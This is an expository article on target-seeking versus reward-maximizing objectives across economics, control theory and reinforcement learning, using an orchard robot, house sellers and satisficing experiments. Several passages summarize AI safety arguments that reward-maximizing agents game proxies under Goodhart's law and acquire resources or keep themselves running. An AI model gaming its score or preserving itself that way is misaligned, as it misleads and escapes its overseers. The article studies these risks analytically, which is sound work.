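# Target-Seeking and Reward-Maximizing Objectives in Economics, Control and Reinforcement Learning

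## What is the difference between seeking a target and maximizing a reward?

In economics, engineering and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses actions in response to its circumstances, such as a shopper, a thermostat, a robot or a chess program. Whoever builds or instructs an agent can give it either a score to maximize or a target. A maximizer picks whatever gives the highest expected score, with no level that counts as enough. A target is a level, range or end state that the agent is meant to reach or hold. A furnace set to 65°F works to a target, as does a house seller who will take the first offer above a certain price.

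In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write that AI agents are typically trained to maximize the expected sum of future rewards, and they trace several dangers to this approach. Giving an agent a target instead might avoid those dangers if the agent stops once it reaches the target. Whether it stops depends on distinctions that everyday language blurs.

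### An agent in an orchard

Suppose someone sends a robot into an orchard with an empty basket. At each moment, the robot's state includes its position, the apples in the basket, the apples left on the trees and the time of day. The robot takes an action, such as walking, picking, waiting or putting an apple on the grass, and the state changes. The change is partly random, because branches can snap and birds can take fruit before the robot reaches it.

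The robot's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard definition, in which a policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, so the choice can be random. For example, the robot might go to the left-hand tree seven times in ten and to the right-hand tree otherwise.

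A reward is a number that the agent receives after an action. Let the robot earn 1 for every apple it picks and puts in the basket. The return, G, is the total reward over an episode, here one day in the orchard. Designers often make later rewards count for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an apple ten steps in the future is worth about a third of an apple now. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and the return is N, the number of apples picked that day.

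The same policy can bring different returns on different days, so we compare policies by their expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, a picker who keeps to the low branches gets 10 apples every day. A picker who uses an old ladder gets 20 apples on half the days and none on the other half, when the ladder breaks. The ladder policy's expected return is ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10, the same as for the low branches, although it never yields 10 apples on any one day.

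### Six ways to word the instruction

The orchard owner has the number ten in mind but could give several different instructions, which differ in what they imply for an eleventh apple. In the table, E[N] is the expected number of apples picked and bₜ is the number in the basket at time t.

| Instruction | Name | Formula | What happens to an eleventh apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick as many as possible | Maximizer | choose π to make E[N] as large as possible | The robot picks it and goes on to the twelfth |
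| Pick at least 10 | Satisficer | accept any π that gives N ≥ 10 | Either way will do |
| Pick exactly 10 on average | Expectation target | choose π so that E[N] = 10 | The robot may pick it, if other days fall short to match |
| Keep the basket near 10 while a family eats from it | Setpoint | keep the error 10 − bₜ close to 0 at every t | Out it comes, unless somebody has just eaten one |
| Pick at most 10 | Ceiling | N ≤ 10 | It stays on the tree |
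| Bring about the state "basket holds 10" | Goal-conditioned policy | choose actions from the state and a goal g, with reward 1 when b = 10 and 0 otherwise | It stays on the tree, because adding it would undo the goal |

A reward-maximizing robot has no particular reason to stop at ten apples. It keeps picking until the trees are bare or the day ends. If the score also subtracted, say, a tenth of a point per apple for battery charge, and more for apples on high branches, the robot would stop when picking the next apple would lose more points than it gained. That stopping point depends on the size of the penalties, so it would shift if cheaper batteries reduced them.

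The economist Herbert Simon gave the satisficer its name. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he proposed a pay-off with only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. The lowest outcome that the decision maker accepts as good enough is called the aspiration level. If that level is ten apples, ten apples and ten thousand apples both score 1. A robot that considers plans one at a time and takes the first acceptable one may well come home with about ten, but only because modest plans happened to come up first, since N ≥ 10 also permits stripping the orchard. When outcomes are uncertain, "at least 10" could apply to every possible outcome or only to the average. Simon required every possible outcome of the chosen action to be satisfactory. The ladder fails that test but passes if the owner asks only for E[N] ≥ 10.

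An expectation target is two-sided, so it excludes stripping the orchard every day. It specifies the average over many runs, and the ladder policy meets the target exactly.

If a robot's setpoint is ten apples in the basket, an eleventh is an error, and the robot corrects it as it would correct a shortage. But if the family has been eating the apples, the robot may need to pick an eleventh apple that day to keep ten in the basket.

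A ceiling of ten apples limits how many the robot picks but gives it no reason to pick any, so a robot that stays in the shed all day satisfies it. In practice, a ceiling therefore comes with another objective, such as "make the best pie you can from at most ten apples", and the agent can be a maximizer in every other respect.

A goal-conditioned policy takes the desired end state as an input. The survey *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says this differs from ordinary reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) in that the agent must act according to different goals as well as different states. The same trained robot can leave 10 apples in a basket today and 3 tomorrow, depending on its goal. If the basket starts with 14 apples and the goal is 10, the robot takes four out. *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* gives the simplest reward for such a task,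 a positive number in the goal situation and zero everywhere else. Discounting then favours quick routes, since a reward of 1 received after T steps is worth only γᵀ at the start. The agent is therefore maximizing a reward that the goal defines.

### Where the ideas came from

Most of this vocabulary comes from three traditions, of which control engineering is by far the oldest. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* begins with the float valves of Greek and Arab water clocks, then describes a furnace regulator built by Cornelius Drebbel (1572–1633), which had screws for changing what engineers now call the setpoint. James Watt's steam engines gained a speed governor at the end of the 1780s, James Clerk Maxwell analysed the stability of governors in 1868, and a general theory emerged during and just after the Second World War, largely from work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. The economic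 tradition dates from two papers that Simon published in 1955 and 1956. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), later described a decision maker who forms an aspiration about how good an option to look for and stops at the first option that meets it, and so never has to work out whether further search would be worthwhile. Goal-conditioned learning is the most recent of the three. Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993) presented an algorithm for goals that change over time, which applied what it had learned about one goal to others. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) trained a single function, V(s, g), to estimate the long-term reward obtainable from state s when the goal is g, including for combinations of state and goal that were not used in training. The people who developed these ideas wanted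 steady machines, manageable decisions and efficient learning, and any restraint in what an agent takes from the world was at most a side effect.

### Three meanings of bounded resource use

Many people nevertheless now hope that targets will make agents restrained, so restraint needs a definition. An agent's resource use is bounded if its use of inputs, effort and computation stays below a fixed limit however long it runs and however much is available. The apple-maximizer fails this test even in a small orchard. It takes a finite number of apples there, but it would take more in an orchard twice the size with more hours of daylight. The limit has to come from the agent's objective or design, and it must still hold when more resources are available.

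People who ask for bounded use may have any of three things in mind.

A ceiling of ten apples directly limits how many the robot can acquire. A setpoint of ten limits how many are in the basket at once, but not how many the robot picks over time. If the family eats three apples a day, the robot picks 1,095 in a year, even though the basket never holds more than ten. The robot keeps picking as long as people keep eating, and if the family ate twice as many apples, it would pick twice as many.

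A target of ten apples doesn't limit how much effort the robot puts into checking that it has ten. Suppose it miscounts one time in a hundred. If its errors are independent, the chance that two counts are both wrong is one in ten thousand, and for three counts it is one in a million. The chance never reaches zero, so a robot whose score is the probability that the basket holds exactly ten can always gain a little by counting again or building a better scale. It would keep checking without limit even though it already had ten apples. To prevent this, the owner has to add a limit on checking or a rule that 99% confidence is enough.

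The two objectives can also differ in risk, meaning the chance and size of the harm the agent accepts along the way. The low branches and the ladder have the same expected return, so an expectation target of ten gives no reason to prefer either. A sharp threshold can even make an agent take more risk than a maximizer would. Suppose the robot has six apples late in the day and can get the other four only by climbing a tall tree, but loses everything if it falls. A maximizer of the expected count climbs only if the chance of success is above 60%, because at 60% the expected count is 10 × 0.6 = 6, which it already has. An agent scored solely on whether it reaches ten climbs at any chance above zero, because six apples score no better than none.

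A design can therefore limit one of the three and leave the others unlimited, so whether a target limits resource use depends on which resource is meant.

### Goodhart's law

The main reason to want bounds is that a score can differ from the thing it stands for. The orchard owner wants good pies this autumn and healthy trees next spring, but the robot's score is a count of apples. At first, raising the count also serves the owner, because the first apples the robot picks are ripe and within easy reach. After that, the robot can keep raising the count by collecting hard green fruit, then bruised windfalls, then apples from branches that break under its weight and bear nothing the next year.

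Economists and computer scientists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote that a regular pattern in data tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Here "target" means anything people aim at, whether a score to maximize or a level to reach. Bengio and colleagues describe the law using two correlated objectives, A, which people want but cannot easily formalize, and B, its practical approximation. Optimizing B improves A up to a point, after which the correlation breaks down and A gets worse while B keeps improving. They expect the damage to grow with ability, because a more capable agent finds more of the ways in which A and B differ. They add that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to acquire resources and keep itself running as means to that goal.

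Karwowski and colleagues measured how often increasing optimization of a proxy reward eventually lowers the true return. They used small artificial environments, including grids, branching trees and randomly generated decision problems. They drew a true reward at random, built a series of proxy rewards increasingly distant from it, and trained agents on the proxies with increasing optimization pressure. They counted a Goodhart drop whenever the true return was lower at full pressure than at some gentler setting, which happened in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. The other four-fifths showed no such drop, so maximizing a proxy is far from always a mistake. The percentage applies to those randomly drawn rewards and is not an estimate for robots or chatbots. The result does show that a modest mismatch between two reward functions can be enough to cause the drop, without trickery or bad luck.

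Stopping at ten apples is a crude way of stopping before the turn. It works if ten comes before the turn and the robot gets its apples in the way the owner imagined. A story in the textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* shows how the second condition can fail. A new worker at a nitroglycerin factory was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees, a sensible ceiling. The supervisor noticed that the batch was dangerously hot and found the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap. Everyone got out just before the explosion. A lower ceiling would not have helped, because the worker was controlling the reading rather than the temperature of the batch.

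## Is a target just another quantity to maximize?

Some targets can be restated exactly as a score to maximize. For example, a robot that wants at least ten apples is maximizing a score that is 1 for ten or more apples and 0 for fewer. If every target could be restated this way, targets and maximization would differ only in wording. But the restatement fails for an expectation target, and for a satisficer it omits the rule that decides what the robot does.

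### Rewriting a target as a score

Let f be a function that turns each possible value of N, the day's count of apples, into a score. Plain maximization uses f(x) = x. For "at least k", use Simon's two-valued pay-off, which is a step:

f(x) = 1 if x ≥ k, and 0 if x < k

The step score is always 1 or 0, so its average equals the probability of getting a 1, and E[f(N)] = P(N ≥ k). A robot that maximizes this average chooses the policy most likely to reach k. If some policy is certain to reach k, the maximizing policies are exactly those that pass Simon's strict test, which requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory. If none is certain, no policy passes the test, but the average step score still ranks policies by their probability of reaching k.

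For a setpoint, use the squared deviation with a minus sign:

f(x) = −(x − k)²

The score peaks at 0 when x = k and falls on both sides, so a robot with too many apples gains by putting some back. To keep ten apples in the basket all day, the robot maximizes the sum of these scores over every moment of the day, where x is the number of apples in the basket at that moment. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) treats the step, the squared deviation and the absolute distance −|x − k| as versions of one problem, which has ordinary reward maximization as a special case.

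A robot with any of these scores is maximizing something, but the shape of the score changes what it does. When the robot had six apples and could climb a tall tree for the other four, climbing was worthwhile under the plain count only if the chance of success was above 60%, and under the step score if there was any chance at all. With squared deviation, six apples score −16, ten score 0 and the empty basket after a fall scores −100. If p is the chance of success, climbing is worthwhile only if −100(1 − p) > −16, which means p must be above 84%. Once the robot has ten apples, an eleventh adds 1 to the plain count, adds nothing to the step score and lowers the squared score by 1. Under the step score, the robot also still has an incentive to keep recounting.

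An agent scored on the day's total also needs to know its total so far. With the step score, the next apple is worth a full point to a robot with nine apples and nothing to a robot with ten. The orchard robot can check its basket. For agents whose surroundings hold no such record, Ávila Pires and colleagues add a running total, called the stock, to the state. Without discounting, the stock for a target of ten starts at −10 and rises by 1 with each apple, so the agent always aims for a stock of zero, whatever the original target.

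### Maximization as a search for an unknown target

The translation also works in the other direction. Economists usually describe choice under uncertainty with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for its value to the decision maker. A rational decision maker picks the option with the highest expected utility. *Expected Utility without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1995) showed that expected utility can be read as the probability of meeting a target that the decision maker does not know.

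Their derivation is short. Suppose that u never falls as x rises, and that it has a lowest and a highest value. Subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range changes no rankings and makes u run from 0 to 1. Given a technical condition about jumps, a function that rises from 0 to 1 is the cumulative distribution function of some random number T, meaning that u(x) is the probability that T is at most x. Let T be independent of N, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Then

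E[u(N)] = Σ P(N = x) · u(x) = Σ P(N = x) · P(T ≤ x) = P(T ≤ N)

where the sums run over every possible number of apples x. Each product is the chance that the robot picks exactly x apples and that the target turns out to be no higher than x. Independence justifies the multiplication. Added together, the products give the total chance that the robot meets the target.

Suppose the family wants a pie but hasn't said how many apples, T, the recipe takes. If the robot knows that T is 10, u is the step score. The low branches yield 10 apples every day, so they meet the target with probability 1. The old ladder yields either 20 apples or none, with equal probability, so it meets the target with probability ½.

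Now suppose T is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 20. Then u(x) = x/20, and expected utility is E[N]/20. The low branches meet the target with probability 10/20 = ½. The ladder also meets the target with probability ½, because it succeeds whenever it yields 20 apples and fails whenever it yields none. Dividing by 20 doesn't change how the options rank, so this robot makes the same choices as one that maximizes the expected count.

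The match holds only if the robot can pick at most 20 apples. A maximizer would still gain from a twenty-first apple, but a robot whose target lies somewhere between 0 and 20 would not. For the robot to imitate a maximizer in an orchard of 10,000 apples, T has to range from 0 to 10,000. No single T works for orchards of every size, because the count then has no upper limit, which breaks a condition of the theorem. Castagnoli and Li Calzi deal with this by refitting the distribution to whatever finite range of prizes is available. A maximizer can therefore be described as an agent whose unknown target grows with the supply, which is why its resource use has no fixed limit.

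Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, proved the same equivalence from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, which treat probabilities as the decision maker's own judgements. They concluded that nobody can tell whether a person who obeys those axioms is maximizing expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target. They also pointed out that the usual way of measuring utilities already makes them probabilities. The utility of x is the probability p at which someone would be indifferent between getting x for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

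The equivalence gives a different explanation of caution. If low targets are more likely than high ones, u rises steeply at first and then flattens. With u(x) = √(x/20), for instance, the low branches have a probability of 0.71 of meeting the target, while the ladder still has a probability of ½. An economist would call this robot risk-averse. Castagnoli and Li Calzi interpret risk aversion as having a pessimistic benchmark, in which the worst outcomes are the most likely.

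Castagnoli and Li Calzi's extension of their theorem to any prizes the decision maker can rank covers squared deviation, even though the score drops after ten. The owner can rank baskets by how close they come to ten apples, and the random target then becomes a random tolerance. For counts from 0 to 20, the rescaled score 1 − (x − 10)²/100 is the probability that a miss of |x − 10| apples is within the tolerance.

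The theorem requires the option and the target to be independent. Suppose half the days are sunny, and the owner wants her robot to bring home at least as many apples as the neighbour's robot, which brings 15 on sunny days and 5 on wet days. A policy that also yields 15 on sunny days and 5 on wet days always meets the target. A policy that yields 5 on sunny days and 15 on wet days meets it only on wet days. Both policies yield 15 apples on half the days and 5 on the other half, so they have the same expected utility under any utility function that depends only on how many apples the owner's robot brings home. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2005) accordingly treats expected utility as the special case in which the option and the benchmark are independent.

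This limit applies to utility functions that depend only on the robot's own count, and a maximizer can avoid it by using a score that depends on both baskets. Bordley and LiCalzi sometimes remove the dependence between the result and the target by changing the units. For example, if inflation affects both an investor's returns and the return the investor needs, measuring both after inflation can make them independent.

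### Scores on outcomes and scores on averages

An expectation target is harder to translate. The owner asks for E[N] = 10. Picking ten apples every day meets that target, and so does flipping a fair coin each day to decide whether to pick 0 or 20. The table compares these policies with two that miss the target.

| Policy | Average count, E[N] | Chance of at least 10 | Average squared-deviation score, −E[(N − 10)²] | Score of the average, −(E[N] − 10)² |
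|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 every day | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 20, by coin flip | 10 | ½ | −100 | 0 |
| 20 every day | 20 | 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 0 every day | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 |

On squared deviation, the sure ten gets 0 and the coin flip gets −100, as bad as never picking an apple. The reason is a standard identity:

E[(N − 10)²] = (E[N] − 10)² + Var(N)

The variance, Var(N), measures how much the count varies around its average. A robot that maximizes the squared-deviation score therefore has to get the average right and keep the variation small, whereas the expectation target covers only the average.

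No other score on the day's count can replace the expectation target either. Suppose the average of some score f reached its maximum, M, for exactly the policies with E[N] = 10. The coin flip is one of them, so ½f(0) + ½f(20) = M. The robot could also bring home 0 every day or 20 every day, so neither f(0) nor f(20) can be higher than M, and both must equal M. But then a robot that stays in the shed every day also scores M with an average count of 0, which contradicts the assumption.

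The last column of the table does single out the right policies, because it applies the function after taking the average. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. It distinguishes E[f(G)], which applies f to each return and then averages, from f(E[G]), which averages the returns and then applies f. It proves that the second form is one of five formalisms that can each express a task the other four cannot. An agent can maximize f(E[G]), so an expectation target can be called a maximization. But the quantity being maximized is a property of the whole policy, so an owner who finds 20 apples in the basket one evening can't tell from that whether the robot is on target.

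In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the agent a set of acceptable averages for several measured quantities at once, instead of a single score. For example, a shopper should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The set contains every combination of o oranges, a apples and total cost c with o, a ≥ 0 and c ≤ o + a = 10. A shopper who spends €6 has done no better than one who spends €9. The agent never combines fruit and money into one number, so it has no exchange rate between them to exploit.

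### Choosing among acceptable options

Fruit at €6 and fruit at €9 are equally acceptable, so the choice between them must depend on something other than the target. Likewise, picking ten apples and picking every apple in the orchard satisfy "at least 10" equally well. Translating the instruction into a score preserves the target, but we can't predict from that score which plan the robot will carry out.

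A satisficer therefore needs a second rule for choosing among acceptable options, and that rule can matter more than the target. Simon's rule was to take the first acceptable option. A maximizer that accounts for search costs also stops at some level, but that level depends on the costs. Bordley and LiCalzi's model uses only the language of targets and still optimizes, so their theorem does not show that a person who takes the first acceptable house is a maximizer. A robot might instead choose the acceptable plan that uses the least battery, or the one that yields the most apples. Under the last rule, it would strip the orchard every day, even though it accepts exactly the same plans as a satisficer.

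A member of SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that do not maximize, warns that an agent choosing at random among acceptable plans may pick unsafe ones too often. If 300 of 1,000 acceptable plans break branches, a robot that picks uniformly among the 1,000 each day breaks branches on about 30% of days. The member would rather pick a plan that does well on general safety criteria. Dima and colleagues also use the choice among acceptable plans to steer their agent towards more conservative behaviour. An ordinary maximizer can apply such criteria only among options that tie for the highest score.

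Ties can also make an agent wait forever. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe a task with two actions. One gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the other gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. There is no deadline, and the score is 1 if the discounted return is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the agent assumes it will act well later, waiting one more step doesn't lower its expected score, because any positive return gets the full score, however late it comes. If it breaks the tie in favour of waiting, it faces the same tie at the next step, waits again and ends up with 0. An agent that maximizes the discounted return has no such tie, because a reward of 1 is worth less after a delay. A deadline also solves the problem, because waiting on the last step forfeits the reward.

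The tie-breaking rule could also be counted as part of what the agent maximizes, because whatever plan the robot carries out maximizes a function that gives 1 to that plan and 0 to every other. SatisfIA's *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* raises this point in a footnote and therefore defines a maximizer by its procedure, as an agent that takes an objective function and searches for the action with the highest expected value. Such a function can be constructed afterwards for any robot, so it doesn't help predict what a robot will do. To predict whether any apples will be left on the trees tomorrow, the owner has to know how the score changes after the tenth apple, whether it applies to each day's basket or to the average, and how the robot chooses between plans with the same score.

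## How do people and firms decide with aspiration levels?

To use Simon's rule of taking the first acceptable option, a satisficer needs a way to set its aspiration level. In 1955 Simon illustrated both the rule and how to set the level with someone selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. "Take the first offer of at least $15,000" is then a complete rule. It can treat $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory because the seller may never have both offers to compare.

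Stopping at the first acceptable option can save a lot of work. From a typical mid-game chess position, eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. Simon tried this method on two such positions and had to examine fewer than 100 sequences, because a player who wants a clearly winning move can stop once they find one.

The aspiration level can also change. Simon proposed, as a "vague principle", that it rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Raising the level leaves fewer acceptable options, and lowering it eventually makes something acceptable. An agent can instead keep its level and look for new options, which Simon considered the more persistent approach. When he gave friends and students a problem in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin, they tried to invent safer choices that the problem did not allow.

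Simon (1956) asked how simple a decision rule could be and still produce the adaptive behaviour that people and animals show. His answer, as *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) summarizes it, was that an organism with very limited mental abilities can survive if its satisficing rule suits its surroundings.

Artinger and colleagues reviewed more than 60 years of research on satisficing and found two largely separate traditions. One studies decisions under risk, where the decision maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. These decisions have a best strategy, and satisficing can do worse than it. The other tradition studies uncertainty, where nobody can list the outcomes in advance, and problems such as chess, where there are too many possibilities to compare. In those cases, researchers can only compare satisficing with other methods that people could use.

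### When every look has a cost

Even under risk, satisficing can be the best strategy if searching costs something. Suppose a seller gets one offer a week, equally likely to be anywhere from €200,000 to €300,000, and each week of waiting costs her €2,000. She knows all this and wants the highest expected price after waiting costs. To simplify the arithmetic, we can subtract €200,000 from each offer and divide by €100,000, so that an offer X is uniform between 0 and 1. The weekly cost, also divided by €100,000, is c = 0.02.

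Let z be what she can expect if she refuses the current offer and then continues in the best possible way. Every week looks the same from where she stands, so z stays constant. She should accept any offer above z and refuse any offer below it. If she continues, she pays c, sees a new offer and ends up with X or z, whichever is larger:

z = −c + E[max(X, z)]

Rearranging gives

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

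The right-hand side is the average gain from one more look, where an offer below z counts as no gain. At the best threshold, this gain equals the cost of the look. With uniform offers, the chance of beating z is 1 − z and the average margin is (1 − z)/2, so

0.02 = (1 − z)²/2, which gives z = 0.8

The seller should therefore take the first offer of at least €280,000. One offer in five is that high, so she waits five weeks on average. The table compares this threshold with others.

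| Lowest acceptable offer | Average wait in weeks | Average sale price | Average after waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200,000 | 1 | €250,000 | €248,000 |
| €250,000 | 2 | €275,000 | €271,000 |
| €280,000 | 5 | €290,000 | €280,000 |
| €290,000 | 10 | €295,000 | €275,000 |
| €298,000 | 50 | €299,000 | €199,000 |

This seller maximizes expected money, but she behaves exactly like a satisficer with an aspiration level of €280,000. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon similarly showed that the best acceptance price on any day is the price the seller can expect to get later if the house doesn't sell that day.

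We could tell the two apart by changing the cost of waiting, provided the satisficer kept her level fixed. If a week cost only €20, the maximizing seller would hold out for €298,000 and wait 50 weeks on average. Her expected number of looks is 1/√(2c), which grows without limit as the cost of a look approaches zero. A satisficer who kept her level at €280,000 would still wait five weeks on average. If she instead followed Simon's principle and raised her level whenever search became easier, she would wait longer too.

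A threshold can be the best rule even when searching is free. In the secretary problem, an employer sees applicants in random order, can hire only the one she has just seen, and wants the best of them all. Artinger and colleagues describe the optimal strategy, which is to let the first 37% go by, use the best of them as the aspiration level, and hire the first later applicant who exceeds it.

### Do people stop at a threshold?

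Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested this with students at New York University. In each round, a student chose from 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money. Each amount was a calculation written in words, with three or seven additions and subtractions, so working out its value took time and effort. The students knew the distribution of the amounts, which averaged about $4. In a first experiment, 22 students had no time limit. They missed the best option in almost 38% of rounds and earned an average of $3.12 a round less than they could have, or 17% of the maximum.

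A student who misses the best option may have stopped searching early or made an arithmetic mistake. To find out which, Caplin and colleagues ran a second experiment with 76 students that recorded provisional choices as well as final ones. Students had up to two minutes and could change their selection at any time. Their pay depended on what they had selected at a random moment, revealed only after the round, so they had good reason to keep the best option they had found so far selected.

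If people examine options one by one, they should switch only to larger amounts. Of the 76 students, 68 fitted this pattern better than at least 95% of simulated students who made the same number of switches but chose at random. Caplin and colleagues then used those 68 students' choices to estimate a stopping threshold for each version of the task.

| Number of options | Threshold with 3 operations | Threshold with 7 operations |
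|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A decision was consistent with the threshold if the student kept searching with less than that amount or stopped with more. About 86% of decisions were consistent for the short calculations and about 78% for the long ones. Stopping arbitrarily would give 50%. The thresholds were estimated from the same decisions, so the fit looks somewhat better than it would on new data. On the other hand, a single threshold for all students ignores real differences between them, and six of the 68 students made decisions consistent with it less than half the time.

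Two other explanations fit the students' behavior less well. If students had searched for a fixed time, finding a large amount early would not have made them stop early, but it did. If they had examined every option and made arithmetic mistakes, those mistakes would have had to be very large, and students would have switched to worse options more often than they did.

The thresholds only partly match the formula for the best stopping rule. They were lower for longer calculations, as they should be when each look takes more effort. But the formula gives the same threshold for 10 options as for 40, because the expected gain from the next look is the same. The students' threshold for short calculations was $6 higher with 40 options than with 10. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students were using a rule of thumb from everyday life, where looking through a larger selection also teaches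 people what is available. Because the threshold rose with the number of options, these aspiration levels would not keep effort below a fixed limit. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), who tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure, also found a stopping rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

### When the odds are unknown

The seller could calculate her threshold of €280,000 only because she knew how likely each offer was. Simon pointed out that this takes almost complete information about the offers in every future period, which real sellers don't have. If offers actually range from €200,000 to €270,000 and she insists on €280,000, she will never sell and will pay €2,000 a week indefinitely. A satisficer with an impossible aspiration level can therefore use more resources than a maximizer who knows the odds.

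Simon's solution was to start with a high acceptance price, watch the offers and adjust. Artinger and colleagues restate it in three steps:

1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an option meets it.
3. If nothing does within a fixed period, change the level by a set amount and return to step 2.

Suppose the seller starts with a threshold of €280,000 and lowers it by €10,000 after every five weeks without a sale. She cannot sell in the first ten weeks, because no offer can exceed €270,000. On average she sells after about 15 weeks and has about €232,000 left after waiting costs. With full knowledge of the market, she would have set her threshold at about €253,000 and ended up with that much on average. She is about €21,000 worse off for not knowing the market, but she sells the house without having to estimate any probabilities.

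Used-car dealers set prices in much the same way. In a study of an online car market that Artinger and colleagues describe, almost all the dealers started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. Two nearly identical cars on the same lot can therefore have different prices because one has been there longer. Dealers in densely populated areas with more competitors cut prices sooner, which makes sense because a car that attracts no buyer there is probably too expensive. The study shows that dealers adapt their rule to local conditions, but this alone doesn't show that no other rule would earn them more.

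Other businesses use fixed levels. Developers of office towers and shopping malls reported that they invest if they can get at least a certain percentage return within two or three years. Richard Cyert and James March made aspiration levels central to their 1963 theory of how firms behave. They proposed that a firm's aspiration level depends on its own recent results, its earlier aspirations and how other firms are doing. A firm whose competitors are growing may therefore never stay satisfied with what it achieves. If performance falls short of the aspiration level, managers look first for solutions close to what they already do and search more widely only if those fail.

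Artinger and colleagues argue that satisficing does well where the future is hard to predict or there are too many possibilities to calculate. A simple rule has few quantities to estimate from past data, so it is less likely to fit chance patterns that won't last. For example, some marketing managers use a rule that predicts customers will buy again only if they have bought something within a certain number of days. Across 60 data sets, this type of rule predicted future events better than more complex statistical methods, including random forests. This result supports using simple cut-offs for prediction, but it is weaker evidence for ending a search at the first acceptable option, as the car dealers and the house seller do.

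### Several goals without a common scale

House sellers and car dealers can judge an offer by its price, but someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige, and may not know how much salary a better climate is worth. Simon allowed for this by giving each goal its own aspiration level. Some evidence suggests that people choose this way even in small matters. Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe (2012), in *A Satisficing Choice Model*, tracked people's eyes as they chose between brands of instant noodles. According to Artinger and colleagues, a model with a separate minimum for each feature predicted the choices much better than one that added the features into a single utility.

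In 1962 the economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten proposed aspiration adaptation theory, a procedure for adjusting several such levels. *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (Selten, 2011) explained it with a firm that cares about both profit and market share. As a small example, suppose the orchard owner sells cider and considers four levels of yearly profit and four of local market share. She doesn't know which combinations are possible, but she can check any one by asking her staff. The table shows what they would tell her.

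| Yearly profit | 5% share | 10% share | 15% share | 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | possible | possible | possible | impossible |
| €20,000 | possible | possible | possible | impossible |
| €30,000 | possible | possible | impossible | impossible |
| €40,000 | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible |

She starts from last year's levels, a profit of €10,000 and a market share of 5%. At each step she tries to raise whichever goal is more urgent at that point by one level, and if that isn't possible, she tries the other. At first she worries about profit and raises it to €20,000, which is possible. Market share now seems more urgent, so she raises it to 10%. Then she returns to profit and raises it to €30,000. Neither €40,000 with a 10% share nor €30,000 with a 15% share is possible, so she stops and carries out the plan for €30,000 and 10%.

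If she had started from €40,000 and 15%, she would have had to lower her aspirations. The theory assumes that there is one goal she lowers first. If that goal is profit, she tries €30,000, finds it still impossible with a 15% share, and goes down to €20,000. She can't raise either goal from there, so she settles on €20,000 and 15%.

The owner's final plan therefore depends on where she starts. Moving from the first plan to the second gives up €10,000 of profit for five percentage points of market share. A maximizer would have to decide whether a point of market share is worth more than €2,000, but the owner never makes that comparison.

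However, she moved past several possible plans and stopped only when she could no longer improve either goal. If demand for cider doubled and she added higher levels to her scale, she would keep raising her aspirations. The theory explains how someone can pursue several goals without assigning a value to each, but it doesn't specify a level at which they have enough.

Selten and his colleagues tested the theory with a computer game in which participants ran a monopoly for 50 periods. Participants chose goals, such as profit, quality or brand awareness, and set an aspiration level for each. The software showed whether those levels were possible and whether they could be improved. The theory predicts that people raise exactly one level if improvement is possible, lower exactly one if their levels are impossible, and otherwise go on to the next period. Selten reported that participants had more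 than one goal in 92% of cases and that the theory's predictions did much better than chance. But the software was built around goals and aspiration levels, which may have encouraged participants to think in those terms. *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation* (Selten, 2008) also found that some participants whose levels had stabilised departed from the theory to look for higher profits.

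In another of Selten's experiments, participants managed a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. Some had to state their goals, including how bad a crisis they wanted to survive, while others simply chose their investments. The second group took more and more risk as long as nothing went wrong. The group that stated goals kept its risk steadier. Selten attributed this to participants noticing that they had learned nothing about crises during quiet periods.

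### Programs that people wrote

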